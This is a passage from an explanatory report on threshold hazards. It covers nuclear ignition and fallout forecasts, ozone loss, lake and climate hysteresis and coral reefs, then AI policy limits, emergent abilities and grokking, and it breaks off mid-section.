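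The figure of 1.6 was also deliberately pessimistic. The calculation assumed that nitrogen nuclei fused whenever they touched, that every fusion released the maximum energy, and that all of this energy stayed where it was produced. It left out the additional energy lost when X-rays pick up energy from electrons on their way out of a large hot region.

Even so, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller recommended more work. They conceded that their argument was complicated and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis, and that some more complex kind of burning remained a distant possibility. Their figures were also only for air and did not show what would happen under water, where the US Navy was already testing bombs. Water is far denser than air and contains much more hydrogen.

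From 1952, Alexander Zucker and other physicists filled the main gap by using a new particle accelerator at Oak Ridge to measure how often nitrogen nuclei fuse. They weren't told why anyone wanted to know. They found that fusion was less likely than the 1946 report had assumed. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, two physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory, calculated that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain a fusion reaction. An ocean with about twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, might sustain one if an explosion of 20 million megatons set it off.

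Wiescher and Langanke point out that the 1946 analysis left out the reaction in which neutrons from a bomb turn nitrogen in the air into radioactive carbon. By the 1960s, nuclear tests had roughly doubled the proportion of this carbon in the atmosphere. The reaction releases too little energy to affect the conclusion, but the omission shows that three good physicists could overlook a process with worldwide effects.

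The record of nuclear tests, none of which ignited the atmosphere, is much weaker evidence of safety than the calculation. A safe test at 20 kilotons could not show that one at 15 megatons would be safe. Also, anyone reading the record would find no ignition in it, because ignition would have left no one alive to read it.

### An isotope left out of the forecast

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, in a test called Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. According to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, its designers expected a yield of five or six megatons and got 15. The fuel contained two isotopes of lithium, and the designers had counted on only one of them, lithium-6, which made up 40 per cent of the lithium. The other isotope turned out to add a great deal to the explosion. (The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) notes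 that the official account of the miscalculation was still classified.)

Bravo is a test of how wrong an expert calculation can be when it leaves out one process, although it did not cross an unknown threshold, since everyone involved expected a huge explosion. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure, whereas the Bravo yield forecast was a best estimate. If yield were proportional to the amount of reactive lithium, counting all the lithium as reactive would have raised the forecast from 6 megatons to 15. The exact match with the actual yield is partly luck, because a bomb is not that simple, but a worst-case figure would have been a much better guide for anyone deciding how far away people should be.

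The forecast of radioactive fallout was also wrong, for a different reason. After a 10.4-megaton test in 1952, monitors accounted for only about 5 per cent of the debris. Some officers concluded that the rest had risen into the stratosphere, where it would stay until it was too weak and scattered to do much harm. The planners of the 1954 tests did not fully trust this theory, but the lack of fallout in 1952 helped persuade them that they need not evacuate the nearby atolls. As a safety margin, they allowed for 12 hours of significant fallout instead of 6, and for smaller particles than before.

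Bravo's fireball lifted millions of tons of pulverised coral, and large radioactive particles fell quickly even from the stratosphere. Fallout reached Rongelap Atoll, 110 miles away, about five hours after the explosion. The planners' margins allowed for errors in the processes they had included, but they had not included this rapid fall from the stratosphere. The 1952 record of little fallout covered only the debris that monitors had found.

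The US government at first blamed a change in the wind. It evacuated 236 islanders and 28 American servicemen, according to the National Security Archive, but only after the fallout had exposed them. Brookings puts the number of overexposed islanders at about 665. The fallout also hit a Japanese fishing boat 14 miles outside the official danger area, and one of its 23 crew members died that September. The United States then made the danger area ten times larger. Public anger over the test helped bring about the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere.

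### The ozone hole

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would damage the ozone layer. CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine then destroys ozone in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

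ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out unchanged, so it can destroy thousands more ozone molecules. But the second step needs single oxygen atoms, which are much more common at a height of 40 km than at 20 km. Most of the chlorine is also held in hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate, which do not destroy ozone.

Models based on this chemistry predicted a slow decline. Bhartia and McPeters, who worked on NASA's satellite measurements, recall in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (2018) that scientists expected the world to lose about 1 per cent of its ozone per decade. The scientists expected to see the change first at an altitude of around 40 km, where there is little ozone.

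In May 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that early-spring ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by almost half in ten years, as EBSCO's *Researchers Discover a Hole in the Ozone Layer* recounts. The loss was at a height of about 20 km, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *25th anniversary of the discovery of the ozone hole*. A local loss in one season can't be compared directly with a global average, but nothing in the models had suggested a decline this large anywhere.

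The models lacked reactions that take place on cloud particles. In the Antarctic winter, the stratosphere becomes cold enough (about −78°C) for thin clouds to form. Hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate hardly react as gases, but they react on the surface of the cloud particles and release chlorine gas. When sunlight returns in spring, it splits the chlorine gas into atoms. Most of the ozone destruction at that height then happens through a different cycle, in which two ClO molecules combine, so it doesn't need single oxygen atoms. The rate of this cycle is roughly proportional to the square of the amount of ClO, so doubling the ClO roughly quadruples the rate.

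The Antarctic ozone layer therefore had a temperature threshold that was missing from the models, and its response to chlorine was much steeper than in the models. Susan Solomon and colleagues proposed the cloud chemistry in 1986, when some scientists still attributed the ozone loss to rising air or the solar cycle. Research flights in 1987 provided the decisive evidence.

### Why the satellite did not settle it sooner

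Gavin (2017), in *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?*, reports that NASA's satellite team noticed the low ozone readings before Farman's paper appeared, contrary to the popular story that NASA's computers threw them away and nobody noticed. The software flagged any value below 180 Dobson units, equivalent to a layer of pure ozone 1.8 mm thick, as unreliable. When the team processed the October 1983 data in the middle of 1984, it noticed a large increase in flagged values over Antarctica.

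The team first suspected the instrument, then compared its readings with those from a ground station at the South Pole, which had recorded about 300 units, roughly twice the satellite's figure. The ground readings were wrong, apparently because of an operator's error, and the station later withdrew them. Better readings from the following October agreed with the satellite. In December 1984 the team submitted a summary of its results for a conference the next August, but Farman's group published first.

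The flag was sensible because the software could not reliably interpret ozone totals far outside the range of 200 to 650 units. It calculated ozone from the light reaching the satellite, using 21 standard profiles of the atmosphere that covered that range. But the profiles came from past measurements, so the software was least able to measure ozone when atmospheric conditions were new.

The evidence was also scattered among different people. In October 1983 Jonathan Shanklin, one of Farman's co-authors, wrote to a NASA centre to ask whether satellites could confirm readings of around 200 units, but that centre did not run the satellite instruments. A Japanese scientist reported low ozone values at a conference in 1984 and attracted little notice. Gavin blames poor communication more than excessive trust in software, and the dates support that view. The delay lasted less than a year, whereas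 the models had lacked the cloud reactions for a decade.

### When to trust a mechanism

A mechanistic forecast is trustworthy when it includes every relevant process, researchers have measured its coefficients under the right conditions, independent groups agree, and its margin is larger than its likely error. Few forecasts meet all four criteria, so it helps to know how much each failure matters.

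Nobody can prove that a list of processes is complete, but some omissions are harmless. If a calculation rules out igniting the atmosphere but leaves out a way for hot air to lose energy, its conclusion still holds, because including that loss would only make ignition harder. Leaving out a source of energy could make the conclusion wrong. The forecasts of Bravo's yield and of ozone loss both left out processes that made the danger worse. Someone checking a reassuring forecast should therefore look mainly for missing processes that would increase the hazard.

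A coefficient measured accurately under one set of conditions may not apply under another. Chemists could measure how slowly two chlorine compounds react as gases and learn nothing about how fast they react on ice. The reproduction number of monkeypox in Congolese villages did not apply to the network in which the virus spread in 2022. When a coefficient is impossible to measure, as it was for nitrogen fusion in 1946, a forecaster can use the worst value that physics allows. This can rule out a threshold but is much less useful for locating one, because the worst case may be far from the true value.

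Independent checks matter because a calculation may be wrong in ways its figures don't reflect. In 2010 Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg argued that when a calculation gives a tiny risk, most of the real risk may come from the chance that the argument behind it is flawed. For example, a calculation might put the risk of disaster at one in a billion. If one such calculation in a thousand has a serious flaw, and the risk in those cases is one in a hundred, the overall risk is about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the calculated figure.

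Suppose two reviewers each have a 90 per cent chance of finding such a flaw. If they work independently, both will miss it only one time in a hundred. But if they rely on the same list of reactions, both will miss any reaction that isn't on it. Agreement among ozone models was weak evidence for this reason, as they all lacked the cloud chemistry. The Oak Ridge measurements were a better check on the ignition calculation because they could have contradicted one of its main assumptions. Weaver and Wood's later analysis also helped, although it was not fully independent because Wood was a protégé of Teller's.

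A margin means little until someone compares it with the errors in similar forecasts. Bravo's yield was 2.5 times the upper end of its forecast, so even a planner who had doubled the forecast would have prepared for too small an explosion. The ignition calculation had a much larger margin. It would have been wrong only if fusion had supplied at least 60 per cent more energy than the worst case allowed, in air thousands of times hotter than any bomb has made it.

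A forecast that fails some of these tests can still be worth acting on. Molina and Rowland's theory identified the right chemicals, although models based on it got the speed, altitude and season of the greatest loss wrong. Bhartia and McPeters note that planning to phase out ozone-depleting chemicals had begun before anyone discovered the ozone hole. If governments had demanded an accurate forecast first, they would have started later.

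### A mechanism for every hazard

One objection to this approach is that a clever person can invent a mechanism for any disaster. In 1953 Commander Elbert Pate, the weather officer for the American nuclear tests in the Pacific, suggested that a large explosion might start a typhoon. Typhoons grow from small disturbances, and many start in that region. But Pate did not say how large a disturbance was needed, so a test with no typhoon could not count against the idea, because a believer could always reply that the air had not been unstable enough that day.

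A mechanism is usable if it includes a measurable quantity and the value at which behaviour should change. Szilard's condition includes both, as do some models of AI feedback. For the atmosphere, the quantity is the ratio of energy lost to energy gained, and the critical value is one. People can then work out how far away the threshold is and look for evidence against the mechanism before anyone crosses the threshold. A mechanism without a quantity and a critical value fits whatever happens, so by Bayes' theorem no observation can make it more or less likely.

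Dismissing every mechanism that lacks a number would still be a mistake. Alvin Graves, the scientific director of the tests and one of Pate's critics, pointed out that it would take about 1,000 atomic bombs a minute to match the energy of a moderate hurricane. That reply is weaker than it sounds, because a small trigger can release a large store of energy in any system close to a threshold. Graves gave a better answer by ordering a study of the weather during the 1954 tests. Weather officers found extra high cloud near the fireballs, but no significant change in showers and no self-sustaining storm.

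## Judging whether a crossing can be undone

If nobody can say exactly where a threshold lies, it is important to know whether people could undo a crossing. That depends on whether the old regime comes back when the control parameter returns to the threshold, how much further back the parameter must go if it doesn't, and whether the damage goes away as well. A crossing can be easy to undo in one of these respects and hard in another. A chain reaction in a tank of uranium solution stops once k falls below one, but the workers' radiation doses remain. A murky lake can stay murky long after farmers cut back on fertiliser, but when it does clear, its plants and birds can return.

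### A lake with two thresholds

A shallow lake can be clear, with plants covering the bottom, or murky with algae. Fertiliser and sewage carry phosphorus into the water, which feeds the algae, and the algae shade out the plants. When algae use up the oxygen near the bottom, the sediment also releases phosphorus that it stored in earlier years. Mäler, Xepapadeas and de Zeeuw (2000), in *The Economics of Shallow Lakes*, describe this with one equation:

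dx/dt = a − bx + x²/(x² + 1)

Here x is the amount of phosphorus in algae, a is the load from the land, and b is the rate at which the lake loses phosphorus, for example through its outflow. The last term is recycling from the sediment, which is tiny when x is small, then climbs steeply as x grows and levels off at one.

With b at 0.6 and a at 0.1, the right-hand side is zero at x = 1/3, x = 1/2 and x = 1. The lake is clear and stable at x = 1/3, and murky and stable at x = 1. The state at x = 1/2 is an unstable threshold between them. The same load can therefore sustain either a clear lake or a murky one.

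As the load, a, rises, the clear state and the lip move toward each other. They merge when a reaches 0.1021, and x then climbs from about 0.4 to about 1. Cutting the load back to 0.1 does not clear the water, because the murky state still exists at that load. The murky state disappears only when a falls just below 0.09. This pattern is called *hysteresis*, and the cod's slow recovery resembled it.

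The gap between the two thresholds depends on b.

| b | Load at which the lake turns murky | Load at which it clears | Cut needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | no jump | no jump | – |
| 0.6 | 0.102 | 0.090 | 12% |
| 0.55 | 0.083 | 0.047 | 43% |
| 0.5 | 0.067 | never | – |

At b = 0.65, phosphorus rises steeply over a narrow range of loads but falls back along the same curve as loads drop. At b = 0.5 or below, recycling keeps a murky lake murky even if no more phosphorus arrives, so managers would have to change b to clear it.

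Managers can also push the lake past its tipping point without cutting the load further. At a load of 0.1, anything that brings x from 1 to below 1/2 will clear the water for good. *Critical phosphorus loading of different types of shallow lakes* (2008) recommends this for lakes well between their two thresholds, where changing the food web can force the switch.

The best load for the people around a lake may be close to the point where the lake turns murky. In an example that balances farming against clean water, Mäler and colleagues find that the best steady load is 0.1, which is 2 per cent below that point. Two communities that each choose their own load can end up with a murky lake and a total load of 0.21. If they then agree to cooperate, they must cut the total below 0.09 before they can raise it to 0.1.

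### How Lake Veluwe cleared

Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands is 1.5 metres deep on average, and underwater plants covered much of its bed until the late 1960s. Ibelings, Portielje and colleagues report in *Resilience of Alternative Stable States during the Recovery of Shallow Lakes* that the plants vanished when phosphorus in the water exceeded 0.20 milligrams per litre and came back only when it was below 0.10.

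In 1979 the lake's phosphorus load fell from more than 3 grams per square metre a year to about 1. Algae soon dropped by about three quarters from their peak, but the water stayed murky because wind and bream, a fish that feeds in the mud, kept stirring up the bottom. Plants later recolonised the shallows, and for some years the water above them was clear while the deeper parts stayed murky. Commercial fishing then reduced the number of bream. The whole lake was clear from 1996, 17 years after the phosphorus load fell.

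Ibelings and colleagues conclude that stirred-up sediment delayed recovery more than recycled phosphorus did, but acknowledge that field data alone can't prove cause and effect. If they are right, the equation predicts the two thresholds but is based on the wrong feedback for this lake. Someone who trusted it would have kept cutting phosphorus and left the bream alone.

Recycling seems to have been the obstacle at Shagawa Lake in Minnesota. A treatment plant cut the phosphorus entering from outside by 80 per cent in 1973, but according to the Resilience Alliance, the bottom water still lacked oxygen in 1981 because the sediment kept releasing phosphorus. Sometimes people can't even restore the control parameter. UW–Madison's *Study shows eutrophic lakes may not recover for a millennium* describes a lake surrounded by soil so rich in phosphorus that runoff could keep the water murky for centuries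 after farmers change their methods.

*From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* (2026) explains that whether a lake has two states depends on its depth, how its water circulates and how much conditions fluctuate.

### The Atlantic circulation

The oceanographer Henry Stommel found the same pattern in 1961 with a model of two boxes of water joined by an overflow and a narrow tube. One box stands for the warm tropics and the other for the cold North Atlantic. The temperature difference drives a flow between them. Fresh water added to the northern box weakens the flow, and the salt feedback described earlier weakens it further.

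Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues (2021), in *Overshooting tipping point thresholds in a changing climate*, use a simplified version:

dy/dt = F − y[1 + 6.2(1 − y)²]

F is the supply of fresh water to the north, and y is the difference in salinity between the boxes. The strength of the flow is proportional to the expression in square brackets. At F = 1.1 the model has two stable states, with flows of about 9 million and 2 million cubic metres a second. Solving the equation for the points where a stable state disappears shows that the strong flow collapses when F rises past 1.30 and restarts when F falls past 0.96, which is 26 per cent below the collapse point.

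The gap was much wider in the detailed climate model in which van Westen and colleagues collapsed the circulation. After the collapse, they slowly reduced the amount of fresh water they were adding. According to *Memory operator ensembles indicate proximity to criticality in simulated AMOC transitions* (2026), the circulation collapsed when they were adding about 530,000 cubic metres a second and recovered only at about 80,000, a cut of 85 per cent. *Projection, Memory, and the Validity of Scalar Early-Warning Signals* (2026) dates the start of the recovery slightly earlier, when they were adding about 125,000. Some of the gap is delay, because the supply kept changing. But it changed by only 300 cubic metres a second each year, so even a delay of 200 years at each end would explain little of the gap.

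This is one model, and climate models may overstate or understate the stability of the real circulation. Researchers long suspected that the models were too stable. But in newer simulations extended to 2300, the deep part of the circulation vanished in every model given the highest emissions, and in at least one model under each lower scenario. In *Is AMOC collapse too unstable in climate models?*, Drijfhout and Sanchez-Franks (2026) ask whether these models tip too easily, since observations show no downward trend and some of the models warm too much in response to greenhouse gases.

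### The Antarctic ice sheet

In *The hysteresis of the Antarctic Ice Sheet*, Garbe, Albrecht and colleagues (2020) warmed a simulated ice sheet by one degree every 10,000 years until it melted, then cooled it at the same rate. They also held the temperature at each of many levels until the ice stopped changing.

| Warming above pre-industrial | Eventual result |
|---|---|
| around 2°C | West Antarctica partly collapses |
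| 6 to 9°C | more than 70 per cent of today's ice goes |
| above 10°C | almost no ice remains |

Two feedbacks cause most of the ice loss. Much of West Antarctica's ice rests on ground below sea level that slopes down towards the interior. As the edge of the ice retreats, it reaches deeper ground where the ice is thicker and flows out faster. At higher temperatures, melting lowers the surface of the ice into warmer air, which melts it faster.

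Regrowing the ice takes far more cooling than the warming that caused the loss. In the model, the West Antarctic ice began to collapse at about 2°C above pre-industrial temperatures and did not return to its present extent until the climate was at least 1°C below them, a gap of about 3°C. At 6°C of warming, the Antarctic ice sheet held less ice when the climate was cooling than when it was warming, by an amount equal to more than 20 metres of sea level. The 2°C figure depends strongly on the model's settings, so it is much less certain than the existence of a gap.

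### Passing a threshold briefly

A slow system can cross a threshold without tipping, because it takes time to leave its old state and can return if conditions improve soon enough.

The valley equation used earlier, dx/dt = m − x², shows how much time there is to undo a crossing. Suppose m has dropped to −e, just past the bifurcation. The state then drifts away at the rate −(x² + e), most slowly where the valley used to be. The whole passage takes π/√e, so quadrupling e halves the time.

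Ritchie and colleagues use a more exact rule for a control parameter that rises past its threshold and comes back down along a parabola. The system is safe if

overshoot / D < 16(τ/t)²

where D is the distance from the threshold down to the level at which the parameter finally settles, t is the time spent above the threshold, and τ is the time the system takes to recover from a small disturbance at that final level. Suppose the threshold is at 4°C of warming, the temperature finally settles at 1.5°C, and τ is 100 years.

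| Years above the threshold | Largest safe overshoot |
|---|---|
| 400 | 2.5°C |
| 800 | 0.6°C |
| 1,600 | 0.2°C |

If τ were only 10 years, 400 years above the threshold would be safe only with an overshoot below 0.03°C.

In a simple model of the Atlantic with the threshold set at 4°C, the circulation collapsed after a 1°C overshoot when temperatures took about 3,500 years to settle, but survived a 2°C overshoot when they took 1,150 years. Which system survives can also depend on how high the peak is and how long it lasts. A 3.5°C peak that lasted too long destroyed the modelled ice cap but not the Amazon forest, which had a higher threshold. When temperatures peaked at 5°C and returned to 1.5°C within 120 years, the forest died because it responds quickly, but the ice cap survived.

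These results come from very simple models with assumed thresholds. The models treat each system separately, although one tipping system can help to tip another. The results also depend on the planet cooling quickly, which may be impossible with available technology. The study gives people a reason to keep trying after they may have crossed a threshold, but one outside scientist worried in Mongabay's *Reversing warming quickly could prevent worst climate change effects* (2021) that people would read it as permission to wait a century before acting. Liski and Salanié's planner has the same reason to keep trying while a slow system has not yet tipped, because the planner should pull back if retreating would reduce the damage.

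### Have the corals already tipped?

The Global Tipping Points Report 2025, by 160 scientists, reported that warm-water coral reefs were crossing their threshold. Global Tipping Points' *Case Studies* puts that threshold at 1.2°C of warming, with a range of 1 to 1.5°C, and warming has already reached about 1.4°C. The report gives a probability above 99 per cent that reefs will tip if warming settles at 1.5°C. According to the report, warming must fall back below 1.2°C, and eventually to 1°C, to keep reefs on any meaningful scale.

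Heat makes corals expel the algae that feed them, which turns the corals white (bleaching) and often kills them. The latest global bleaching event began in 2023 and affected more than 80 per cent of reefs. Reefs have usually recovered between such events, but the coral ecologist Michael Studivan says in Scientific American's *Coral Die-Off Marks Earth’s First Climate ‘Tipping Point,’ Scientists Say* that they no longer really do.

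Some reef scientists accept that reefs are declining but not that their collapse is inevitable. Vogt-Vincent (2026), in *Global coral reef collapse is not inevitable*, objects that a common measure of heat stress assumes corals never adapt. The measure multiplies a heatwave's length in weeks by the degrees above a fixed past temperature, the old normal for the warmest month. Four weeks at 29°C, where 28°C used to be normal, counts as four. On this measure, even 2°C of warming would bring reefs a score of at least eight nearly every year by the end of the century. But corals already survive heat that would have killed many of them fifty years ago. In models that include evolution, reefs could begin recovering after 2050 if warming stays within 2°C, although Vogt-Vincent is less hopeful about the Atlantic. Reef scientist Peter Mumby also expects some reefs to survive 2°C, according to e-mc2.gr's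 *Planet’s first catastrophic climate tipping point reached, report says*.

The two sides disagree mainly about whether the threshold can move. A temperature that kills corals today may not kill them in 2080 if they adapt, though they can probably do so only if warming is slow enough. The report's 1°C target is the low end of the range for where reefs tip. Nobody has measured the temperature at which lost reefs would return, so the target doesn't show hysteresis. The mass bleaching is good evidence of severe harm, but much weaker evidence that the harm is permanent.

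### Thresholds that work the same in both directions

A chain reaction has no hysteresis, so draining the cooling jacket at Tokaimura was enough to stop it.

Most epidemics fade after R falls below one, but the decline takes time and the deaths cannot be undone. If 1,000 people are infectious when R drops to 0.9 and stays there, they will lead to about 9,000 more infections. If it drops to 0.5, they will lead to about 1,000. Pushing R well below one therefore prevents many more cases than getting it just below one.

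A reversible regime helps only if people can move the control parameter back. A reactor operator can reinsert a control rod, and a city can isolate patients, but nobody can recall a mutation that helps a germ spread or an AI model that its developer has released for anyone to copy.

### Learning by trial

When a crossing is easy to undo, people can find the threshold by crossing it. If the threshold lies somewhere between 0 and 100, a manager can try 50, then keep halving the remaining range, and locate it to within one unit in seven trials. Fermi's group crossed their threshold on purpose because they could stop the reaction by pushing the rod back in. If a crossing is permanent, the first trial at 50 has an even chance of causing a disaster.

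Hysteresis makes the consequences of a mistake hard to predict. In the lake equation's more general form, the recycling term is r·x²/(x² + m²), where r is the maximum recycling rate and m is the phosphorus level at which recycling reaches half that rate. While x is small, the term is close to (r/m²)x², so we can estimate r/m² from measurements in clear water, but not r or m separately.

Two lakes both have b = 0.6. One has r = 1 and m = 1, and the other has r = 1.69 and m = 1.3, so r/m² is 1 in both. At a load of 0.05, their phosphorus levels differ by about 0.1 per cent, and they turn murky at similar loads, 0.102 and 0.096. But the first clears when the load falls below 0.09, while the second stays murky even with no load. Careful measurement of their responses could show that either lake was close to turning murky, but would hardly show which one would recover. *Understanding, Predicting,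 and Managing Regime Shifts in Lakes* (2017) accordingly warns managers not to conclude from models fitted to past data that a change will be easy to reverse.

When there are many lakes, managers can learn from the first few that turn murky and protect the others. There is only one Atlantic circulation and one West Antarctic ice sheet, so the first event that shows where the threshold lies may come too late to help. The clearest sign that West Antarctica had crossed its threshold would be ice that kept retreating after warming stopped. If Garbe and colleagues are right, restoring the ice lost by then could require a climate colder than the preindustrial one.

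## Telling policy limits and benchmark jumps in AI from real thresholds

Scientists disagree about whether an ice sheet has a threshold, but they agree on what one would be. In AI, people use the word for three things: a level set by a law or company that triggers a duty, a sudden rise in a test score, and a change in how a system behaves or feeds back on itself, as when AI speeds up AI research. Only the third is a threshold hazard in the sense that applies to uranium and measles.

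### Limits that people choose

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". *Article 51* presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the developer must then notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model for serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A developer can argue that its model is less capable than the presumption implies, and the Commission can apply the same duties to a model below the compute limit.

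A model trained with 1.01 × 10²⁵ operations uses 2 per cent more computing than one trained with 0.99 × 10²⁵, and users probably wouldn't notice the difference. A gap of the same size between the two uranium piles described at the start of this report determined whether the reaction died out.

The limit is meant to reflect the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the Commission must also amend it when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will have passed 10²⁵ by the end of 2028. The research group Epoch AI considers training compute a useful proxy for capability, but points out that regulators will have to deal with a large number of models or keep raising the limit.

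Companies set limits on what a model can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before deploying a model with "High" capability, and also during development if the model reaches "Critical". In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model then in development. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. Four weeks later it released the model with stronger safeguards, and its *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that Astra had reached Critical.

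The abrupt change that August was in the company's judgement, after a few days of tests. The definition depends on words such as "many" and "hardened", so nobody could name the moment when Astra met it. Still, this limit describes something attackers would care about, unlike a count of operations. A chosen limit can also be a good precaution against a real threshold if it is set far enough below it, like the 2.4 kg limit on uranium at Tokaimura. But physicists had measured the critical amount of uranium before anyone set that limit. No one has measured an equivalent for AI, so crossing a policy limit without incident provides very little evidence about whether a real threshold lies further on.

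### When the scoring makes the jump

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They concluded that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. On many tasks, models did no better than chance up to some size and much better beyond it. Wei later collected examples in *137 emergent abilities of large language models*.

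In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that many of these jumps came from how the models were scored. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) recounts that they replotted results using continuous measures, such as the probability a model gives to the right answer, and found mostly smooth improvement. They accepted that some jumps might be real.

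*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) simplifies the argument to a hidden score that rises steadily with the logarithm of a model's size, and a test that reports only whether the score exceeds a pass mark. Suppose the score rises by one point with each tenfold increase in size, and the pass mark is 9.5. Models scoring 7, 8 and 9 all fail, while a model ten times the size of the one that scored 9 scores 10 and passes.

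Long tasks have the same effect without any pass mark. Suppose a task has 50 steps, one mistake ruins it, and mistakes are independent.

| Reliability per step | Success on a 5-step task | Success on a 50-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | about 1 in 70,000 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 77% | 8% |
| 99% | 95% | 60% |

Testers who recorded only completed 50-step tasks would see almost no successes until reliability per step passed 90 per cent, then a rapid rise. If they recorded each step instead, they would see mistakes fall from 20 in a hundred to 10, 5 and 1, and could calculate the success rates for 50-step tasks in advance. That calculation depends on the assumption that steps succeed or fail independently. If a model with 90 per cent reliability learns to catch and correct half its mistakes, it performs like one with 95 per cent.

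A jump that comes from the measure can still be a jump in what a system can do. If breaking into a network takes 50 steps in a row, an attacker whose AI fails at step 49 gets nothing. With 90 per cent reliability at each step, the attacker needs about 194 attempts per success on average, and with 99 per cent fewer than two. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo's argument is therefore encouraging for forecasting but has no bearing on how much harm a jump could do. There could also be a real threshold even if the measure underneath a jump rises smoothly, as k did when Fermi's group added layers. But the steep curve in the table is not a threshold hazard by itself, because nothing in it becomes self-sustaining.

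The arithmetic can also show when scoring explains only part of a jump. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27 per cent on a hacking exercise in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 76 per cent in November. If each challenge took ten independent steps, reliability per step rose from about 88 to 97 per cent, so the rate of mistakes fell by more than three quarters in three months. That would be fast progress even when measured per step.

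### Jumps that survive a smoother measure

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on what happens within neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude that the choice of measure explains some reported jumps but not all. Researchers have seen sharp changes in continuous measures and in the networks' internal workings. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes a finding by Zhengxiao Du and colleagues that abilities appear when a model's *loss*, its average error in predicting text, falls to a tipping point, and that the tipping point remains when continuous measures are used.

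Averages can also hide jumps. If a model learns thousands of small skills abruptly but at different times, its overall loss still falls smoothly, so a smooth loss curve is poor evidence that every ability will improve gradually.

Chance explains part of the disagreement. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained many models that differed only in their random seed, which sets a model's starting values and the order of its training data. In one experiment they made 80 copies of a small language model, scrambled the final layers of each, and retrained them on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. Some copies scored near zero because they never learned to answer in the required format, and others scored at least 25 per cent, the score expected from guessing. Hardly any scored in between, and the two groups remained distinct when the researchers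 measured loss instead of accuracy. Copies of a model three times as large all scored about 25 per cent or higher.

Each model had either learned the skill or not, but the share that learned it rose gradually with size. Suppose 20 per cent of training runs succeed at one size and 80 per cent at the next size up. A developer who trains one model at each size has a 64 per cent chance of seeing a failure followed by a success, and may mistake this for a threshold between the two sizes.

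Zhao and colleagues found a real minimum size when they trained small models to add long numbers. No run with fewer than three layers learned a method that worked on numbers longer than those in training. At three layers, a few runs suddenly learned one, although most runs succeeded only at larger sizes. For a dangerous ability, the size at which it first becomes possible matters more than the size at which it becomes typical, and a single run at each size can easily miss that first success. Infections posed the same problem, since several failed introductions in a row proved little.

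In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of such jumps in Pythia, a family of small language models with copies saved throughout training. They used ten training runs, each with a different random seed, at each of five model sizes. Abilities such as continuing a repeated sequence appeared at different moments in different runs, and earlier on average in larger models. Each appeared just as the model learned which parts of the text to draw on, a selection made by components called *attention heads*. When the researchers applied the attention patterns of 16 heads from just after a jump to the copy saved just before it, most of the missing ability appeared. This is close to a response measurement, because they changed one part of a model and measured how much its output changed. However, the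 patterns came from a model that already had the ability, so the method explains a jump but does not forecast it.

### Hidden progress in delayed generalisation

*Grokking*, which Alethea Power and colleagues described in 2022, is the clearest case of a gradual change underlying a sudden one. They trained small networks on clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 = 2 on a twelve-hour clock. A network soon gets all its training sums right by memorising them, but does little better than chance on sums it has not seen. Much later in training, its score on the unseen sums suddenly climbs.

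In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out that a trained network does the sums using trigonometry, in effect adding angles around a circle. They then measured how much of this machinery, or *circuit*, earlier versions of the network contained. The circuit had grown steadily while the test score was flat, and the score rose once the circuit was complete and the network had lost what it had memorised. Anyone who saw only the test scores would have had a long flat record and no warning of the rise.

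Researchers have also used the theory behind grokking to make successful predictions. Vikrant Varma and colleagues explained grokking as a competition between memorising and a general method, with training favouring the general method when it can produce the same answers more efficiently. They predicted that a network that had learned the general method could also lose it, and confirmed this by training such a network further on less data.

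But Nanda and colleagues needed the finished circuit before they knew what to measure. Barez and colleagues report that researchers found nearly all evidence of this kind by looking back from a known outcome, which is also the weakness of many climate and ecosystem studies. They add that nobody has shown that the numerical results from grokking apply to training large language models.

### Forecasts made before the ability appears

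Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested in advance a warning sign for copying, the ability to predict B after A when A was followed by B earlier in the text. Copying requires a component that finds the earlier match, and that component depends on a simpler one, which forms first and looks at the previous word.

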